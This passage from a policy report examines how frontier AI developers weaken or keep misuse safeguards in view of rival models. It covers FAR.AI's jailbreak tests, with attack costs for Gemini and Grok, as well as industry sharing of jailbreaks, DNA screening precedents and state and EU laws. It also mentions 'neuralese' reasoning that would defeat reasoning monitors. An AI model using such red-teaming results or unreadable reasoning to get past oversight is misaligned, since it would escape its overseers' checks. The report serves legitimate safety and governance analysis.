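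Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets fewer conditions. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, one factor it considers is the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on this reasoning, or to keep its own model better protected than the rival's.

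Google also argues that some protective measures help society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", but it doesn't specify which measures. Google DeepMind (2025) made this point about security for frontier AI systems. The argument works well for protection against theft, because a thief who can't steal one company's model may be able to steal a similar one elsewhere, but it applies less well to refusals, because some people give up after a refusal.

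Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy that dropped this promise. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the reason: "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic worries that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

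The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes a promise to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as Anthropic's current ones, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The policy sets no equivalent minimum for cyberattacks or conventional explosives, even though Claude also resisted FAR.AI's attacks in those domains.

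Anthropic can still justify a decision by pointing to the risk from other companies' models. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the published risk report.

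Conversely, the policy commits Anthropic to making a serious effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, though Anthropic won't necessarily delay a release to do so. A clause like this at Google or SpaceXAI would come close to what FAR.AI wants.

SpaceXAI has no marginal-risk clause. It promises to proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable". This is hardly stricter than the other policies, because the company could decide a risk is acceptable on the grounds that rival models already pose it, and nobody outside would know.

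In the December version, xAI said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The June version contains no such numerical limit. In SecureBio's test in early November, Grok 4.7 failed to refuse about one in five hazardous biology questions. That is roughly four times the old limit, though the two sets of questions are different.

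### For and against these clauses

If a company's safeguards gave the public no protection because attackers could use another company's model, the safeguards would only burden honest customers. A company that held back its models for the sake of such safeguards could also lose money and influence to less careful rivals. Anthropic argues that holding back its models would reduce its ability to do safety research.

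Companies might also break stricter promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the new policy by one of its supporters at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this view, the new version makes an existing condition clearer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for the company to be honest about these constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

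The case for relaxing safeguards depends on the strictest version of the weakest-link claim. Suppose two of four companies have strong safeguards, and one of them abandons its own because the other two are weak. By the earlier calculation, the share of attackers who get help rises from 71% to 88% if half of attackers give up after each refusal, and from about 94% to 98% if one in ten does. The public also loses a company that might have noticed and stopped an attacker. Because its policy gives no number, OpenAI would have to decide whether four more successful attackers in every hundred "meaningfully" increase the risk.

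OpenAI requires itself to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the less careful rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That prevents it from becoming the weakest company, but its safeguards could still become much weaker. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 85 and the weakest rival's scored 30, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 31. If every company had the same clause, they could all end up just above 30. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully is therefore more important, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement.

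The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI (Fortune, 2025). GovAI similarly fears that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

FAR.AI is in an awkward position because publishing evidence that two capable models are cheap to break gives rival developers some of the proof they would need to lower their own safeguards. None of the four companies seems to have announced doing so. But only OpenAI's policy clearly requires an announcement when a company lowers its safeguards, and a company could stop improving them without invoking any clause.

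FAR.AI could reduce this danger by putting less emphasis on the claim that everyone is only as safe as the weakest model. Its softer claim gives leading developers a reason to keep their safeguards and the others a reason to improve theirs.

### What companies already share

The main channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's list of announcements. In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability.

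Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their security. It doesn't specify who shared what or which flaws anyone fixed. Sharing between the companies is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Google's result in July suggests that this kind of sharing isn't enough. Google helped found the Forum and had been part of the agreement for more than a year, yet FAR.AI broke Gemini with techniques that mostly came from public sources. Google may not have received the relevant jailbreaks, or it may have had them and put other work first, but either way it had access to the basic ideas.

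SpaceXAI doesn't seem to be a member of the Forum. In December xAI cited the Forum's advice on testing among the practices it drew on, but the reference was gone by June. The Chinese companies that develop the most capable open-weight models aren't members either.

Companies cooperate more readily when their own business is at stake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three rivals were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. A company loses directly when somebody copies its model, but much less when an attacker it refused goes to a competitor.

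Gleave thinks that, besides jailbreaks, developers could share the requests they use to train models to refuse, or at least the instructions for generating them. This would save a smaller team much of the work of building a data set from scratch. He doubts that sharing between companies in the same country would have much downside, but sending material about weapons abroad could break export rules. A company might also feel uncomfortable training on a rival's data, and some of its safeguard code would be useless on anyone else's systems.

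How widely to share data depends on the subject. Gleave would be fairly comfortable publishing much of a cyber data set, because people already know which activities are offensive. In biology he would share privately, because attackers could learn what to look into from a list of questions that a model must never answer. Sharing examples of harmless questions would also help, because independent researchers have few good data sets for measuring mistaken refusals.

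Some gaps arise where one company sells access to another's models. FAR.AI buys much of its access through OpenRouter, the broker that Kriminal also used, and Gleave doesn't think the developers can tell who is sending the requests. He suggested that brokers pass on a consistent pseudonym for each customer. A developer could then notice that the same person kept making alarming requests, without learning the person's name. Brokers and developers would have to agree on a system, but they wouldn't need new science to build it.

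Gleave also suggested that companies require a deposit of perhaps $500 before giving an account access to their latest model. An attacker who lost an account before spending the deposit would have to pay again. A company that did this alone might lose honest customers to rivals that let people start for free, so it would be easier if several companies did it together.

### Testing each other and giving notice

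Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. They switched off some external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests, so the results are better evidence of how the models behaved than of how well the finished products would resist an attacker.

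A version of this exercise with all safeguards switched on would be more useful. It would give a company early warning from people who know how to build the same defenses. But a competitor has an interest in finding faults, and a company that expects a poor result can decline to take part. An outside tester that uses the same method for everyone is more credible, provided it doesn't depend on one of the companies for its income.

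Gleave said that many developers were reluctant to agree even to advance notice, which ought to be easier because it requires a company to disclose very little. At a recent FAR.AI workshop on whether people will still be able to monitor a model's reasoning by reading it, someone proposed that developers tell each other before training a model that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. They would not have to explain how they did it, but Gleave said that many still saw this as giving away intellectual property.

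Such a model would defeat the reasoning monitor that Gleave prefers, although the proposal wasn't about safeguards against misuse. If companies won't reveal one fact about how they train a model, they will probably be even less willing to make more ambitious agreements, such as warning each other before they weaken a filter. Gleave concluded that a third party will probably have to step in.

### The antitrust problem

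Competition law gives companies another reason to be cautious. It restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint promise not to release a model until it meets a certain standard could look like an agreement to limit what customers can buy.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks under an arrangement that the Forum says complies with antitrust law. A joint promise to hold back any model that fails a test would probably carry more antitrust risk, because it would affect what the companies sell and when.

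Companies can avoid some of this risk by acting separately. If FAR.AI publishes a standard and each company decides for itself to meet it, the companies haven't agreed on anything. Anthropic's promise to match better protections also needs no deal with competitors, because it depends on what they have done. When companies act separately, however, none can hold another to its decision.

### Developers that don't want to join

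Most of these tools affect only companies that choose to use them. SpaceXAI can ignore the Forum's jailbreak collections, decline to exchange tests and refuse to give notice. A common scale for rating jailbreaks would apply somewhat more widely, because an outside tester can use it on any model. The scale would also make Shah's reply to FAR.AI harder to repeat, since the tester could report how severe each jailbreak was.

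Public rankings can reach the most developers. FAR.AI needed only paid access to test Gemini and Grok, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents the ranking as a way to hold developers accountable. But a company can dismiss a bad score or cite another ranking in which it does better, and the rankings disagree enough to make that easy. Grok's rise on F5 Labs' index by November is encouraging, but we can't tell whether public criticism caused it.

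Rankings are more likely to work if they influence someone the company can't ignore. Before SpaceX filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, several safety groups warned its prospective investors about xAI in a letter. WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s IPO* quotes Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who supports the letter. Hedley considers xAI's safety practices the worst among the leading developers "nearly across the board", and argues that SpaceX may therefore face more regulation and lawsuits. An investor who believed this would have a financial reason to ask for better safeguards, even if they didn't care about the public.

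Business customers could apply similar pressure. A bank that builds a service on Grok or Gemini could ask for independent test results before it signs a contract. But the bank mainly cares whether the service will leak its data or embarrass it, and cares little whether a stranger can use the same model to plan a bombing. Customers are therefore likely to ask for better protection against some kinds of misuse and not others.

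When FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Gleave called talk of relying on companies' voluntary commitments "nonsense". He said the results showed the need for standards imposed from outside.

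## What governments could require

A shared minimum changes little unless it binds the developer least willing to meet it. Anthropic and OpenAI would pass FAR.AI's Minimal Standard without a law, and if other developers can ignore the rule, attackers can still use the same weakly protected models. No US law yet sets a level of protection against misuse. The EU comes closest, but it largely lets each developer choose its own level.

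### What happened with made-to-order DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for almost 20 years. A customer could order pieces of a dangerous virus, so careful companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks cost money and delay deliveries, and a refused customer can go to a supplier that doesn't check.

In 2009, several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders. Its members estimated that they had about 80% of the world's capacity. The US health department published voluntary guidance the next year. But no supplier had to join the consortium, and a refused buyer needed to find only one supplier outside it.

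Many suppliers' checks were also easy to get past. In a test that became public in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. A regulator that asks only whether a company screens its orders or filters its model's answers won't learn whether those safeguards work.

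The US government then tried to use its spending power. Under a framework that the White House published in April 2024, scientists with federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The framework also covered makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory produce its own DNA and are roughly equivalent to open-weight models. But it did not cover privately funded purchases. In May 2025, just as the requirement was due to apply, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

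DNA screening would also limit AI misuse directly. Someone who gets help with a pathogen from a poorly protected model still has to obtain the material, so a law requiring every supplier to screen well would reduce the danger from weak biology safeguards in any model.

### FAR.AI's three proposals

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments require the Minimal Standard when they buy AI, use the standard to direct their testing, and refer to it in international talks.

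A government could refuse to buy any model that had failed a recent test. The contracts might not need to be large. In the earlier example with four companies, two had weak safeguards, and each would have had to spend $20 million a year on stronger ones to save $14 million. A contract that brought one of them a little over $6 million a year in profit would cover the difference. Once that company had improved its safeguards, the other would have its own reason to do the same.

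The US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025. This gives it influence over all four companies that FAR.AI tested, but not over a developer that doesn't sell to it, such as Moonshot. Any safeguards required by the contracts would also have to apply to the models that a company offers to the public. Otherwise the company could sell the government a carefully protected version and leave the public one unchanged.

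The second proposal is the cheapest, though testing alone wouldn't oblige anyone to fix the weaknesses it found. FAR.AI spent roughly $5,000 on model usage for its random search on Gemini. At that rate, a government institute could run the same search on 20 new models for about $100,000, plus staff and software. The search is enough to identify weak models, so the institute could assign its scarce experts to the models and domains where fixed attacks find nothing. In July, those were Claude, GPT, and biology on all four models.

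As an international reference point, the Standard would give governments a common description of what a model should withstand. Each government could test models with its own harmful requests, so governments wouldn't have to share dangerous questions with each other. The Standard would apply only in countries that chose to take part, and it would bind developers only where a national law or contract required them to follow it.

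### What state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law sets no minimum standard for safeguards. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

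A company with Grok's or Gemini's July results could therefore have complied with the law, provided it had promised nothing better. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. xAI used to limit how many restricted questions a model could answer. If it had kept that limit and then exceeded it, California could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million. xAI has since dropped the limit. When a company changes its framework, the law requires only that it publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

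The law mostly excludes two of the five domains that FAR.AI tested. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not with conventional explosives. It covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A person who uses Grok to write an exploit and then launches the attack is supervising it, so the law mostly doesn't cover the domain where FAR.AI found its $24 price.

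Finding a jailbreak also doesn't trigger a report to the state. Misuse counts as a "critical safety incident" only after it has caused harm, and the harm must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have gone further by requiring large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have barred them from releasing a model that created such a risk, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to report a critical failure of their technical controls if it showed that the risk had increased, even if nobody had been hurt.

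Under that version, the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. FAR.AI's July results would have been useful evidence, because two competitors' models withstood the same attacks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March she signed a replacement modelled on California's law.

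The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the duty to have appropriate safeguards. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Hochul's objection has some merit, because a company can't easily tell in advance what a court will consider appropriate. But the legislature could have addressed it by defining the safeguards more precisely. FAR.AI's Standard is an attempt to do that, though it didn't appear until four months after Hochul signed the replacement.

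From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted documents, examine the company's internal controls and describe any serious departures from the law's requirements. The company must publish the auditor's report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

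The auditor will mostly check whether a company follows its own framework. An auditor with access to SpaceXAI's systems, for example, could still find out why the filters listed in its June framework blocked none of FAR.AI's plain cyber requests. But if the framework had promised only to train the model to refuse, the company could pass the audit with a model that anyone could break for $58.

### What the EU requires

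The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

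Under that chapter, developers set their own limit on acceptable risk, justify it, and adopt safeguards that keep the risk within it. This resembles the American laws, but the signatories also accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If two companies' defenses stop a set of attacks and a third company's don't, the third will struggle to claim that its own are state of the art.

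The Code also covers more of FAR.AI's domains. Its cyber offence category applies even when a model only helps people carry out attacks. But conventional explosives are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

One clause in the Code follows the same reasoning as FAR.AI's argument. As the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows, a developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. That makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the more capable model instead. The Code has no such exemption for safeguards against misuse, so a developer can't drop its filters just because Kimi is available.

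The Commission could not enforce these rules when FAR.AI ran its tests. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, that is up to €300 million, far more than New York's $3 million.

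The main weakness is that the law doesn't specify which tests count. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point this out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They built an index from 19 public benchmarks and tested 18 models. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted each model's worst response to an item instead of its average. Their index also puts xAI slightly ahead of OpenAI on cyber offence, whereas FAR.AI found OpenAI's model far harder to break. A company that fails one test can therefore give the Commission results from another that it passes.

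| Law | Level of protection against misuse | Would it have caught the July failures? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None set; the company follows its own framework | Only if a company had broken its own promises |
| New York, original RAISE Act | "Appropriate safeguards" | Possibly, for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| New York, RAISE Act from 2027 | None set; the company follows its own framework | Only if a company had broken its own promises |
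| Illinois, audits from 2028 | None set; an auditor checks compliance | Perhaps, if the real defenses didn't match the framework |
| EU AI Act and Code | The company's own limit, but often state-of-the-art methods | Possibly, if the Commission had been able to act in July |

### What Washington has done

When FAR.AI published its results in late July, Congress had not passed any specific safety requirements for frontier models. An executive order had called for the government and companies to work together on cybersecurity, and President Trump had hinted that light-touch regulation was coming.

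The federal government has nevertheless shown that it can act quickly. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 was an export control, which the government justified on national security grounds. It also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5. The White House separately asked Anthropic and OpenAI to delay releases over cybersecurity concerns.

So federal pressure fell on the two companies that did best in FAR.AI's test. Officials were probably reacting to how capable those companies' models are, which is defensible if an attack needs abilities that only the leading models have. But pressure on those two companies does nothing about attacks for which Grok or Gemini is capable enough.

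An emergency order is also a poor substitute for a minimum standard. The June order led Anthropic to improve a filter, but other developers learned little about how strong their own safeguards had to be. They may also have learned that letting the government hear about a jailbreak is risky, which could make them less willing to report one.

### Ways to set the level

With a fixed list of attacks, like the one in the Minimal Standard, a company knows what it has to withstand. But it can also train its model against only those attacks, so a regulator could keep some of them secret and replace part of the list every few months.

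A cost threshold would cover any kind of attack. A law might require, for example, that nobody can find a universal jailbreak for less than $1,000. But the result depends heavily on the method. Gemini could have passed or failed based on how FAR.AI's imagined attacker screened candidates. A company could also double its score by doubling its prices. Counting harmful requests or hours of expert work instead of dollars would prevent that.

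Governments could also require each developer to protect its models as well as its peers do, which is roughly what "state of the art" means. The requirement would rise as defenses improved, but it could fall if every company weakened its protections at once. If the best company alone set the level, the others might have to match methods it keeps secret. A regulator could instead require the level of protection that at least two developers had already achieved, and never lower it. In July, the protections on Claude and GPT would have determined that level.

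Audits can reveal things that no outside test can, such as whether anyone investigates alarming accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Audits can enforce a minimum standard but can't replace one, because auditors need something to check against.

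Liability would let companies choose their own level of protection but make them pay when it proved too low. The average payment might not have to be large. In the earlier example, both weak companies would have improved their protection if each attack had cost them about $128,000 more on average. That would happen if victims recovered the full $10 million of damage in about one more case out of every 78.

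In practice they may rarely win, because an attacker may have used several models and deleted the conversations. A small developer may not have $10 million, and after a mass killing even a large one may be unable to pay. The money would also come too late for the victims.

Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by accident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could then be better off publishing a weak policy than paying for strong safeguards.

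The most promising design is probably to require models to pass a test that includes some secret attacks. The passing score would be based on what several developers have achieved, and there would be a limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse. Audits could check the defenses that the test doesn't measure. Liability would help with harms that nobody had thought to test for.

### Objections to a binding minimum

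Any test that lawmakers write into a statute will soon be out of date. They could instead set the aim in law and let an agency update the test, but the state laws give agencies little power to do so. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to a few definitions. New York's new office can make rules to carry out the law, but the additional requirements the law mentions concern reporting and publication. Neither agency has clear authority to require that a model withstand particular attacks.

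Small companies may struggle to comply, so the states exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, and the EU offers smaller firms simpler procedures. But a developer's revenue doesn't matter to attackers. California's lawmakers acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and need further legislation.

The threshold for training computation has a similar flaw, because a developer that trains more efficiently can build an equally capable model and stay below it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code questioned the AI Act's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for a different reason. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, they wrote that it may have been appropriate when it applied to only a handful of models. They drafted the safety chapter for about five to 15 companies whose models match or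 exceed the most advanced.

FAR.AI's argument suggests extending requirements to every model capable enough to help with a serious attack. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best, which would include the leading open-weight models. A small developer could afford the usage costs of a test like FAR.AI's. Building good filters would be harder, so a government that wanted to include small firms might have to pay for filters those firms could share.

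Critics could also argue that companies with strong safeguards would weaken them until they only just met the legal minimum. The earlier example suggests that this would help few additional attackers. Suppose two of four models are strong, and one attacker in ten gives up after each refusal. Then about 94 of 100 attackers eventually get help. Now suppose a law makes the two weak models stop all but the 20 most skilled attackers. About 19 attackers get help if the companies with strong safeguards keep them, compared with 20 if those companies relax to the minimum.

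In this example the minimum stops about 75 attackers, and the relaxation lets one of them get help. Relaxation would do more damage if half of attackers gave up after each refusal, since the number who got help would then rise from 14 to 20. It would do the most damage where only the best-protected models are capable enough to assist an attack. Public rankings that grade models above the minimum would give companies some reason not to relax their safeguards.

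Finally, a developer may gain too much influence over the people who test its models. FAR.AI has worked for OpenAI and ranked OpenAI's model among the best. Its results seem sound, but a regulator shouldn't have to take that on trust. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

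Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, rules to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. Several of the group work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they may benefit if such work grows. More simply, a government could charge large developers a fee, use it to pay for tests, and choose the testers itself. New York's law imposes a similar fee, charging large developers a share of what it costs to run the state's new office.

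### Rules across borders

A government can regulate foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in its market. Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the US AI market. Few companies would give up that market, and most offer the same model everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively created a national standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the EU's Code may similarly influence what people expect of developers worldwide.

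This works much less well for a model that people can download for free. A government can threaten Moonshot's sales, but it can't remove Kimi's weights from the internet. The state laws place duties on whoever trains a model, but not on a company that only hosts somebody else's model or a broker like OpenRouter. That gap is significant because Kimi is too large for most people to run at home. A law could require hosts to filter requests and close suspicious accounts. Attackers could look for a host in another country, but that would take time, and some would be caught or give up.

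Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States can't solve this problem alone. He thinks the United States and China share an interest in stopping terrorists from building bombs or biological weapons, despite their other disagreements. He proposes that they set common safety standards and make access to each other's markets depend on meeting them. The standards wouldn't have to be identical as long as both countries adopted good practices. He considers this "pretty doable", but he expects that an agreement to stop development until researchers solve some problem would be unstable.

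China also set numerical rules in a 2024 technical standard, which requires public chatbots to refuse at least 95% of a set of prohibited test questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The prohibited questions are mostly about political and social content, and the test doesn't require resistance to skilled attackers. But the Chinese standard shows that a regulator can limit both dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals, which FAR.AI's Standard doesn't do.

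Market access may be a weak bargaining tool at present, because Anthropic, for example, doesn't allow people in China to open accounts. A Chinese developer can also gain users and influence abroad by giving its model away, so losing the right to sell it matters less. Gleave also sees a political obstacle, because he said awareness of AI safety is only beginning to enter the mainstream in the United States and China is a bit further behind. Scientists in both countries already talk to each other, but they still have to persuade companies and governments of what they agree on.

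The two governments would also need a way to check compliance. Safeguards against misuse are easier to check than compliance with most arms agreements, because either side can test the other's public models without asking permission. FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro this way within days of its release. But if a test found a serious weakness in an open-weight model already released, the developer could fix only the next version, so an agreement would have to require testing before release.
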